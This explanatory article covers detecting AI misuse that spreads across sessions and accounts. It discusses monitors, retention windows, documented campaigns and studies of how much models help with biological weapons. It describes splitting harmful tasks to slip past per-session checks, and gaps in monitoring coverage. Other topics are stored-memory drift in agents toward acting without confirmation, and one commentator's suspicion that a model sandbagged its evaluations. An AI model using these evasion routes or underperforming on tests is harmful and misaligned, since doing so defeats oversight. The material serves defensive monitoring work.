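# Slow and distributed AI misuse: detecting what no single conversation shows

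## What a check of one conversation cannot see

Slow and distributed misuse of AI is harmful use that shows only when someone reads many records together. A person may split a harmful task among several conversations or accounts, or get help with it a little at a time over weeks. An AI agent, a model that works in a loop and uses tools such as a browser or a mailbox, may also move gradually away from the behaviour its owner approved. Any one of the conversations involved can look ordinary. OpenAI wrote in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) that the most serious AI safety risks "are not always visible in a single interaction".

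Detecting misuse is mostly the job of the provider, the company that runs a model and serves it to users. The provider usually examines a single session, which is one conversation or one run of an agent, with its own context (the text the model has available when it answers). Use of an open-weight model can go entirely unmonitored, since anyone can download the model's parameters and run it without the developer seeing the use.

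### How a provider checks use

People cannot read everything that passes through a large AI service, so software checks it first. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses versions of Claude that it calls classifiers, each prompted or specially trained to recognise one type of violation. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), several classifiers can run at once during a conversation, and together they must process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. When a classifier detects a likely violation, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer entirely. Anthropic also looks at patterns of violations and may warn or close an account.

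According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained human reviewers assess an account or conversation after an automated system flags it. They read the exchange in context and consider the user's behaviour over time, then dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer review or ban the user, sometimes along with that person's other accounts. If they find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. Although the reviewers look beyond one conversation, they start from a flag, so they may never see a long project if no single session looks harmful enough to trigger one.

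This process typically starts with a single-session monitor, a classifier or model that assesses each session without information from any other. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested one that reads the current context and gives it a suspiciousness score between 0 and 1. The provider sets thresholds on that score to determine whether a request is allowed, refused or sent for review. The monitor identified essentially all attacks that took place entirely within one context, at a false positive rate of 5%, meaning that it flagged 5% of harmless sessions.

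A 5% false positive rate is high when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider serves a million sessions and a hundred of them are misuse. A monitor that catches all hundred but wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag about 50,000 harmless sessions, so only roughly one flag in five hundred will be correct. Raising the threshold would flag fewer harmless sessions but miss more misuse. A provider therefore cannot simply act on every weak sign of misuse, yet any one session in a slow or divided project may show only a weak sign.

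### Split tasks, accumulated help and drifting agents

Decomposition means splitting a harmful task into parts that each look harmless. A fraudster who wants customers' passwords might ask for a sign-in page in one conversation and a polite email about account security in another. Web designers and customer-service staff ask for the same things every day. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. The company believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers split the work into "small, seemingly innocent tasks", gave them to the agent without explaining their purpose, and told the agent it was working for a security firm doing defensive tests.

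Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much an attacker gains by splitting a harmful project into parts. They presented the parts of two projects, a kit for stealing passwords and an improvised incendiary weapon, to nine models in three ways. On average, attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time with all the parts in one prompt, 26% with the parts spread over successive turns of one conversation, and 37.4% with a fresh session for each part. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the parts arrived in separate sessions, which suggests that the models did not detect the connection between them. Splitting helped the attacker little against two of the nine models. The experiment tested whether models and their built-in safeguards would allow the work, not whether a provider's monitoring would later have noticed it.

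Help can add up without any such plan. Uplift is how much more harm a person can do with AI than without it, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) assesses it by speed, scale and depth. Cumulative uplift is the total gain from many pieces of help over time. For example, an amateur forger might spend two months asking a chatbot about paper, typefaces and why the last print came out blurred. Each answer would be appropriate for a design student. But the forger keeps the notes, gains skill with practice and learns from corrected mistakes, even if the model starts every conversation afresh.

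Labeling each session "harmful" or "harmless" works poorly here. Isak and Dressman scored their experiments by the share of a project's components that the user had obtained, because a pass or fail score would group someone who had most of what they needed with someone who had nothing. Even that share estimates only what the provider's own model contributed. It leaves out what the user already knew or learned from books, other people or a competitor's model.

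Behavioural drift is a long-running agent's gradual move away from how it acted when its owner approved it. It can happen without anyone misusing the agent. For example, a user in a hurry tells an assistant agent to book a train ticket without asking for confirmation. The agent stores this as a standing preference, and a month later it pays a doubtful invoice without asking.

In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in OpenClaw, a system for personal agents that keep files of memories and instructions between sessions. They ran simulated everyday conversations of 24 turns through it with four models, then scored the changes in the stored files. Higher scores meant the files now called for less confirmation from the user, wider use of tools or more unsupervised action. They also repeated the conversations with one malicious instruction planted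 in each. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the ordinary conversations averaged 5.47, and those with planted instructions averaged between 5.03 and 5.96 across the four kinds of instruction, so routine chat changed the files about as much as a deliberate attack did. The scores cover only what the agents stored for future use, so they don't show whether harmful actions followed.

Drift may take much longer than 24 turns to matter. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes it as unfolding over hundreds or thousands of interactions, with no detectable anomaly at any one step. The survey cites simulations in which behaviour had diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions, but treats that number only as an order of magnitude because real use may vary more or less than simulated use.

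### Content, derived signals and account metadata

A provider looking across sessions can examine only the data it has stored. One kind of data is content, which means the prompts users send and the outputs the model returns, including the files and tool results that pass through an agent's session. Content is the fullest evidence and the most intrusive to keep.

Derived signals are what a provider computes from content, and they can remain after the content is gone. The simplest is a suspicion score or a category label such as "fraud". Another is an embedding, a list of numbers that places a text near others of similar meaning, so that software can find related requests even when the wording differs. Short written summaries are also derived signals. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for concerns about a whole account. It applies this method to agents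 that operate computers and to possible cyber misuse. ChatGPT uses what OpenAI calls safety summaries, short notes that carry context from earlier sensitive conversations into later ones for a limited time.

Account metadata covers who is using the service and how: registration details, payment methods, network addresses, and the times and volume of requests. The word "metadata" often causes confusion because OpenAI's developer documentation also applies it to classifier outputs, which are derived signals, and lists account information, usage statistics and billing information separately as "system data". The difference matters because a provider can hold complete billing records for a customer whose prompts it never stores.

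Metadata can reveal coordination that is not visible in the content of a single conversation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material for their own models. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give well-reasoned insights, a request any office worker might make. The activity looked coordinated because such prompts were repeated on a huge scale and, in one campaign, because accounts shared payment methods and coordinated their timing. Anthropic also used network addresses and other request metadata to attribute the campaigns.

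Account linking means deciding that several accounts belong to one person or one operation. One account may also have several people behind it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions cases of attempted misuse in which outsiders had stolen a business customer's credentials. A monitor that treated such an account as one user would mix the thief's requests with the customer's ordinary work.

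### How long a record lasts and how far back a monitor looks

A retention period is how long a provider keeps a record before deleting it. An observation window is the stretch of past activity that a monitor can use at a given moment, and it can be longer or shorter than the retention period.

A provider that stores every conversation for a month but runs only a single-session monitor has a retention period of a month and an observation window of one session. Storing the text helps an investigator who reviews it after a flag or an outside tip, but it does not help the monitor raise a flag, even if the provider extends storage to a year.

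A window can also cover conversations whose text has been deleted. For consumer chats that Anthropic's systems flag as violations, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets a storage limit of two years for inputs and outputs and seven years for classification scores. A score could therefore still count against an account up to five years after the conversation was deleted, when nobody could reread it to check whether the score was fair.

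A derived signal kept after the text is deleted is only as good as the original judgement. Isak and Dressman object to systems that score each session and discard the content, because a fragment may become significant only when the same user obtains its counterpart several sessions later. If the monitor gave the first fragment a low score and the provider has deleted the text, the provider can't link the two. Isak and Dressman propose keeping a list of the components each user has obtained, which is also a derived signal but preserves more than a single number can.

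The strictest case is zero data retention (ZDR), where the provider agrees not to store prompts and outputs after processing a request. OpenAI's existing checks for ZDR customers judge each interaction individually, without looking at earlier ones. OpenAI and Anthropic are introducing systems that let automated monitors look further back while the customer controls the stored content or the keys to it. Anthropic's monitor examines what the company calls a "rolling window" of traffic, which drops the oldest activity as time passes. If a project lasts longer than the window, the monitor can never examine all of it at once, though it may still carry forward a score or summary of earlier activity.

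### Judging sessions better or joining them together

To find a few dangerous users by joining sessions across time and accounts, a provider has to store the conversations of many harmless ones. How much it gains from this depends on how much joining sessions improves detection beyond what judging each session better would achieve.

Better checks of single conversations can stop many jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or framing requests that get a model past its safety training. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that the first generation of its "constitutional classifiers" had cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It trained these classifiers on examples generated from written rules about what Claude may help with. This improvement required no memory of earlier sessions, because the evidence of a jailbreak is in the conversation being checked.

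If a misuser's session reads exactly like a harmless user's, no classifier that sees only that session, however good, can tell them apart, and the probability of misuse stays at the base rate. Real fragments of misuse are seldom so well disguised. Brown and colleagues found that the parts of a divided cyberattack share subtle features that come from their common goal. How much a check of one session can detect in practice depends on how much of this evidence the session contains.

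In their experiments, a single-session monitor at modest false positive rates caught nearly every attack that ran entirely within one context, but only 20% of those split across separate contexts and accounts. They then built a cross-session monitor (often called "stateful" in papers), which combines evidence from several sessions or accounts. They compared the two monitors in simulated traffic with a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one. When both monitors wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations, the cross-session monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and the best single-session setting caught 55%.

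The 20% and 55% figures come from different tests and measure different things. In the traffic simulation, an attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, so even a monitor with no memory of earlier sessions had many chances to catch an attack split into many parts. Joining the records caught about eleven percentage points more attacks than judging each session alone, but a third of the attacks still got through. The advantage was also smaller at this ratio of harmless to harmful traffic than at ten to one, and a large provider's ratio may well be far higher than either.

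The companies are more definite about the need to link records from separate conversations. Anthropic says it is "not sufficient" to analyse each interaction separately and delete the data immediately, and its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the same reason for requiring storage on its most capable models. Many business customers dislike that requirement, so Anthropic has a commercial reason not to overstate the case for it. But neither source says how many operations the company would have missed without stored records.

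Detecting drift requires a comparison over time. An agent that pays an invoice without asking may be doing exactly what its owner wanted. Only the earlier sessions, or a record of what the owner first approved, can show that the agent used to ask.

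## How long known campaigns ran before they were found

Documented campaigns of AI misuse have lasted from a few days to about nine months. Most of what outsiders know about them comes from reports that providers publish after banning the accounts. These reports often describe methods and victims in detail but give few dates.

The length of an operation is different from the time a provider took to notice it. A group may misuse a model for six months before the provider notices, then for three more while the provider watches. The group may also have started the operation with other tools long before it opened an account. Most reports leave out one or both figures.

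Thirty days of conversation records might have been enough for a monitor to recognise misuse, but too little for an investigator trying to find every victim.

### Cases published in 2025

The longest campaign with a stated duration lasted nine months. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a Chinese group that attacked Vietnamese infrastructure and appears to have compromised major telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural management systems. Anthropic gives no start date, discovery date or number of accounts, but if the nine months were over by publication, the campaign began no later than about November 2024. Analysts found it through "ad hoc threat hunting", their own search rather than a routine alert, and Anthropic added new detection systems afterwards.

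Thirty days of records would have covered about a ninth of that campaign. That would probably have been enough to recognise it, because the group used Claude for nearly every stage of an intrusion. If Anthropic found the campaign near its end, it had already missed it for several months. Older records would have helped only after that, when investigators had to work out which systems the group reached first.

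The same hunting turned up a criminal who used Anthropic's coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month and demand ransoms. Anthropic later dated that finding to June 2025. A month of records would have covered the attacks Anthropic describes, though it does not say when the criminal began. In a third case, someone sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller had advertised on criminal forums since at least January 2025, but that date does not show when the seller first used Claude or when Anthropic noticed.

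Some long-running misuse leaves little evidence in the prompts. North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs under false identities, and asked questions such as how to use Outlook. Anthropic found many of their accounts through public reporting and more through private exchanges of information. Without those leads, even years of stored prompts might have looked like a junior programmer's. Another North Korean group never entered a prompt. It created four accounts on 22 October 2024 from internet addresses and domains that security researchers had already published. Automated checks banned two immediately, and the group abandoned the others.

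In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the espionage campaign against about thirty organisations, in which the attackers gave Claude small, innocent-looking tasks. No start date is available. Anthropic spent the ten days after detection mapping the campaign's extent and banning accounts as it found them. The attackers' software kept track of progress across sessions spanning several days. Anthropic says that the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but that the attackers had avoided notice for long enough to launch the campaign, which could mean days or months.

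Records also continue to expire during an investigation. If a provider deletes records after 30 days and investigates for ten, by the end it can look back only 20 days before the alarm, unless it set the relevant records aside at the start.

OpenAI's ScopeCreep case is a clear example of work spread across accounts. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Bans ChatGPT Accounts* (2025), a Russian-speaking malware developer signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation that made one small improvement to the program, then abandoned the account. A provider that stored conversations for 30 days would hold thirty of these if the developer made one improvement a day, but only one, with nothing to compare it to, if the developer made one a month. The provider would also have to link the accounts.

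### Intrusions in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Chinese-speaking espionage group targeted about fifty organisations. A lead agent divided reconnaissance and work inside victims' networks among many other agents running in parallel. The group saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions, so each session could resume where an earlier one had stopped, with little lost even after a week's pause.

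Anthropic does not say when this operation began or ended, how many accounts it used or how it was detected. Its search for unknown flaws in network equipment produced more than a dozen candidates in one month, so the operation probably lasted at least that long. Thirty days of records might well have shown the intrusions, the reconnaissance and the search for flaws together, but might not have shown where the group obtained credentials it had saved earlier.

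Other attackers used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist switched between keys to mix the requests with those of the rightful owners. Thirty days of records would have covered nearly all of this activity, but it would have been spread across several customers' records. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. Anthropic does not say when anyone noticed, so the time it took to detect this use is unknown.

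Much of the harm in these cases came too quickly for long storage to prevent it. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. A ShinyHunters affiliate went from first access to bulk theft at a software company in hours. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from early experiments with generative models to using them on an industrial scale. The Vietnamese campaign may therefore be a poor guide to how fast a similar group would work now.

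### Propaganda, weapons software and fraud

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives its fullest timeline for a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites. The agency registered the sites' domains within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran the operation from a single Claude account. Anthropic says it "detected signs" of coordination on 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. That date may refer only to the articles, which analysts could have read later. If analysts did notice the signs that day, it was about three months after the network took shape, and the ban would have followed at least eleven weeks later, since the report covers only disruptions from December onward.

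An account's age can also overstate how long the misuse lasted. Freelancers in Russia who wrote software for an armed drone swarm created their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but began the weapons work only in mid-May 2026. Of the nine accounts that Anthropic tied to them, eight had done only ordinary freelance jobs. The weapons work lasted at most about three and a half months, since the report covers disruptions only up to August.

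Volume can give a rough idea of an operation's size when dates are missing. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news, using a program that requested 15 headlines and three full stories at a time. The operation produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, which implies about a hundred runs, or three or four per account. Any one account would have shown only a small part of this activity, and without dates nobody can tell whether the runs took a week or a year.

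A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In the two weeks of April 2026 that Anthropic examined, these personas talked with at least 25,000 users. That period does not establish how long the fraud ran. The instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic says the deception was not visible within any single exchange.

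The OpenAI case with the clearest dates involves a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) dates the request to mid-October. ChatGPT refused, but the user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI published the case in February 2026, so the last report may have come up to four months after the refusal. An investigator with only 30 days of records might have had the reports but not the earlier request.

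### Copying of model outputs

The copying campaigns are the largest cases by volume, and also lack start dates. Anthropic accused three laboratories in February 2026. DeepSeek had collected over 150,000 exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million and MiniMax over 13 million. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

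By September 2026 Anthropic had measured much larger campaigns. It attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. It counted 12.1 million exchanges for DeepSeek in 14 days, 3.4 million for Zhipu in 17 days and over 400,000 for Xiaomi in 20 days. The copying may have begun before these counting periods or continued after them. DeepSeek and Moonshot appear in both the February and September reports. Anthropic treats the later activity as additional attacks, but each laboratory's copying could be a single effort that lasted at least five months and continued after it was publicly exposed.

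Thirty days of records should usually be enough to detect copying on this scale, because a laboratory that wants training data has to collect it in bulk. The harder problem is that the laboratory can divide its traffic among many accounts of different kinds, as Moonshot did. Google (2026) also reports that private companies around the world frequently try to extract its models' abilities.

### The cases side by side

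| Case | Known activity | When the provider noticed | Accounts and targets | What gave it away | Would 30 days of records have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Vietnamese infrastructure | Nine months, no dates | Not given | Accounts not given; telecoms, government and agricultural systems | Analysts' own search | Probably to recognise it, not to reconstruct it |
| Anthropic: data extortion | About a month described, no start date | June 2025 | Accounts not given; at least 17 organisations | Analysts' own search | Yes, for the attacks described |
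| Anthropic: ransomware seller | On forums from January 2025 | Not given | One account | Not given | Perhaps for part of the development |
| The Hacker News: ScopeCreep | Unclear | By June 2025 | Many accounts, one conversation each | Unclear | Depends on the pace and on linking accounts |
| Anthropic: espionage | No start date | Mid-September 2025 | Accounts not given; about 30 organisations | Sustained activity | Unknown |
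| OpenAI: Chinese law enforcement | From mid-October 2025 or earlier | By February 2026 | One account; Japan's prime minister and other critics | Unclear | Might have lost the refused request |
| Anthropic: espionage with saved credentials | Probably a month or more, no dates | Not given | Accounts not given; about 50 organisations | Not given | Probably to recognise it |
| Anthropic: activist with stolen keys | A month in spring 2026 | Not given | Several customers' keys; 42 targets | Not given | Yes, if joined across customers |
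| Anthropic: ShinyHunters affiliates | Three weeks on one key | Not given | Total accounts not given; many companies | Not given | Yes, for that key |
| Anthropic: attacks on AI companies | About four days | Not given | Accounts not given; about 30 companies | Not given | Yes |
| Anthropic: fake news sites | From mid-2025 | Perhaps 11 September 2025 | One account; about 70 sites | Near-identical articles | Probably to recognise it |
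| Anthropic: drone software | From mid-May 2026 | By August 2026 | Nine accounts, one with weapons work | Internal investigation | Only if found by mid-June |
| Anthropic: Bangladeshi fake news | No dates | Not given | 29 accounts, one person | Internal investigation | Unknown |
| Anthropic: dating apps | Two weeks examined | Not given | Accounts not given; at least 25,000 people | Not given | Yes, for the pattern |
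| Anthropic: copying by three laboratories | No dates | Not given; MiniMax while still active | About 24,000 accounts | Shared payments, timing and request metadata | Probably |
| Anthropic: copying by Alibaba | May to July 2026 measured | Not given | More than 3,500 accounts at the peak | Not given | Probably |

In most of these cases, a month of records would probably have contained recognisable misuse. Anthropic does not attribute any of the delays to deleted records. The cases are therefore a stronger reason to examine stored records more closely than to store them longer. Longer storage would mainly have helped investigators trace an operation back to its start, particularly in the Vietnamese case.

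Several discoveries also depended on outsiders. Anthropic found a Kenyan propaganda operation after OpenAI told it about a user who kept returning to ChatGPT, and a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the address behind one ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing emails. When a lead comes from outside, the delay before discovery depends on when someone else notices, and the provider needs records from before that day.

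### Why caught campaigns cannot give a typical duration

The table includes only campaigns that somebody caught. Suppose providers caught 80 of 100 quick campaigns but only 10 of 100 slow ones. Slow campaigns would then be half of the total but only one in nine of the published cases. The real proportions are unknown because nobody can count the campaigns that providers missed.

Going slowly does not always help a misuser, because a longer campaign gives the provider more days to catch it. A monitor with a 5% chance of catching a campaign on any given day would catch a 20-day campaign 64% of the time. If the same work took 200 days and the daily chance fell to 0.5%, the monitor would still catch it 63% of the time. Going slowly helps when the daily chance falls by a larger factor than the pace of work, for example because the monitor filters out weak signs or discards old ones. If the daily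 chance fell to 0.1%, the monitor would catch the 200-day campaign only 18% of the time. Slow campaigns are likely to be missing from the table for this reason, but we cannot tell how many from the published cases.

Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. A company may report a campaign because it was unusually fast or long, and leave out ordinary fraud.

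Even published cases may have started earlier and ended later than recorded. A ban ends the activity that a provider can see, but the people behind it may return. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian propaganda operation that came back after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. Each provider sees only the part of such an operation that passes through its own service.

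The durations also depend on what records providers keep. If a company deletes conversations after 30 days and has no older account history, a campaign that has run for a year may appear to be a month old. Anthropic could describe the Vietnamese campaign as nine months long only because some evidence of its early months survived, in the company's own records or elsewhere.

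## Help with biological and chemical weapons that adds up over weeks

The campaigns described so far took place mostly on computers, where a model can do much of the work itself. Making a biological or chemical weapon also takes planning, acquiring materials and laboratory practice. With the physical stages, a chatbot can only give advice, so its help would probably come in pieces for as long as that work lasts. Researchers have tested whether such advice makes beginners more capable, but rarely over more than a few days.

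### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported what was then the largest and longest randomised trial in a physical laboratory of whether LLMs help novices with biology. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. From late June to late August 2025, participants worked without guidance in 39 four-hour sessions. Staff taught them safety but no laboratory technique. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial did not measure how much a provider's classifiers would have limited the models' help.

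The five tasks ranged from measuring small amounts of liquid accurately to growing cells and producing a harmless virus. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are consistent with anything from models cutting a beginner's chance of success by three-quarters to models multiplying it by more than two and a half.

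The interval is this wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a huge effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one that would still matter.

Partial progress is a better sign that help accumulates. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of people with models than without completed the step. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. An analysis that pooled the tasks afterwards estimated that models raised success on a typical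 task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no benefit.

Participants with access to the models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 900 each over 39 sessions, and 60% uploaded images for analysis. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, but people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Between the second and eighth weeks, the group with models became less convinced that the models were helping. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

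Cumulative uplift is hard to measure from chat records. A monitor that added a point for every laboratory question would give the most persistent users the highest scores, though they may have learned no more than the others. A user's practical results would be better evidence, but a provider learns of them only if the user mentions them or uploads a picture.

### What the trial can say about 2026 models

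The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. These models often made errors in the task that depended most on detailed design, and participants without the background to spot an error could lose days because of it. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

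The trial's finding about practical skill should hold for longer. Better written answers don't give a beginner steady hands or the experience to recognize an unhealthy culture, though better image analysis and more practice with models could narrow that gap. Participants also mostly failed even though the trial supplied the materials and laboratory, which a real project would have to acquire and set up. This gives some reason to think a beginner's project in 2025 would have taken longer than eight weeks, but the trial doesn't show how much a 2026 model would shorten that.

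Repeating the trial with current models would answer the question more directly, but the new trial would need many more participants, or easier tasks, to avoid the same uncertainty.

### Planning is faster than practice

Much of the evidence for dangerous biological ability in models comes from far shorter tests. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. A test like this measures the quality of one answer, but not whether a beginner would ask the right question or could act on the reply.

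In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people more time but kept the work on computers. Beginners answered questions, wrote code and solved longer problems, and had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those limited to the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without models on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

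Ten of the participants in that study worked for two months, but they did separate tasks and alternated between having models and going without. This makes the study a poor guide to whether skill built up from week to week. Models working alone often beat the beginners who were using them, which means many participants were not getting the best available help.

Anthropic has run exercises that are closer to planning an actual weapon. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials showed a notable gain from the model and contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

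In a more recent exercise, teams had 16 hours with Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released to vetted organisations in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results from the model's system card, the company's report on its tests of the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. The plans were still weak, and no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

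If the graders are right, about three weeks of planning now fits into two long days. A provider might then see the whole planning stage in a handful of sessions, and a longer observation window would add little. No study has shown a comparable speedup in laboratory work. The eight-week trial found a modest gain at most, and using a model doesn't make cells grow faster. With faster models, a user's record could therefore show a burst of planning followed by occasional practical questions over a long period.

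### How companies judge their current models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. It says a model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon". The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons and requires a model that can stand in for rare experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because its weaknesses limit how far it can replace those experts.

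The company also judged that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, it explains that the model is highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but has "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" and misjudges which technical details are important. Such errors matter in slow projects because a beginner may not notice them until an experiment fails weeks later. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that this kind of testing would catch a sudden improvement in advance.

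Anthropic's recent models may be close to the CB-2 threshold. Anthropic's June 2026 *Claude Fable 5* system card calls the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and says the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the decision on Mythos 5.1, recommends that Anthropic run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

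OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, one level below "Critical". Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company as saying it has begun preparing to cross the Critical threshold. Among the outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements over the previous model, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two experts thought Astra was weak at coming up with threats. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back, which would make all these results less reliable.

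OpenAI has given this rating as a precaution before. In July 2025 it treated its *ChatGPT agent* as High while acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence of meaningful help. Hong and colleagues were running their trial that month. Their inconclusive result doesn't show that the precaution was wrong, because the trial was too small to rule out the possibility OpenAI was guarding against.

These ratings describe what help a model could give someone. They don't specify how many requests that help would take or over what period, which the designer of a monitor needs to know.

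### Working scientists under suspicion

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, a rare source on real use, describes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. The people involved were working scientists. Anthropic banned their accounts, though CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company could not "assert that they intended harm".

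The case with the clearest duration involved bird flu. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) reports that a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using it to plan studies, analyse data, interpret experiments and write. The work appeared to be at an early planning stage. It could have helped scientists recognise a dangerous strain in nature, or helped someone create one. Anthropic's classifiers kept the researcher from using its more capable models, but the work continued with weaker ones.

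Another case came to light in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a single request to draft a grant application for research that could have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more dangerous. The application described the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the project to a military institute. It also found that the user had reached Claude through an intermediary platform that bypassed regional restrictions. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned under new identities, so following the project further would have depended on linking the new accounts to the banned ones.

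Users in these cases seldom ask for a weapon. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, thinks the danger comes from incremental, specialised help. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity and identified about 35 distinct research efforts that might be concerning, according to *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026). Specialists could investigate that many one by one, but readers cannot tell from this number how many were dangerous, how many Anthropic missed, or how long each had been running before those 30 days.

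### The pattern a monitor must expect

Past weapons projects lasted much longer than any of these experiments. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, began trying to make biological agents in 1990 and repeatedly failed. It turned to chemical weapons around 1993, killed people with nerve gas in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The cult had money, its own premises and members with scientific training, yet almost five years passed between its first biological efforts and the subway attack, and even the chemical work took about a year to produce a deadly attack.

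We can't tell from one cult in the 1990s how long a project would take now. Its members had no AI to consult, and they spent part of those five years on failed attempts and changes of direction. A similar group today might save months of reading and planning, but it would still have to obtain materials, build facilities and repeat failed work. It might ask a model many questions when something went wrong and none for months while it waited or tried something else.

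The eight-week trial also compressed its laboratory work into five sessions a week, for a total of 39. An amateur with one free evening a week would need 39 weeks to complete as many, and a monitor with a 30-day window would cover only four or five sessions at a time. Most participants had not finished after all 39 sessions, so a successful project could easily take more than a year at one session a week.

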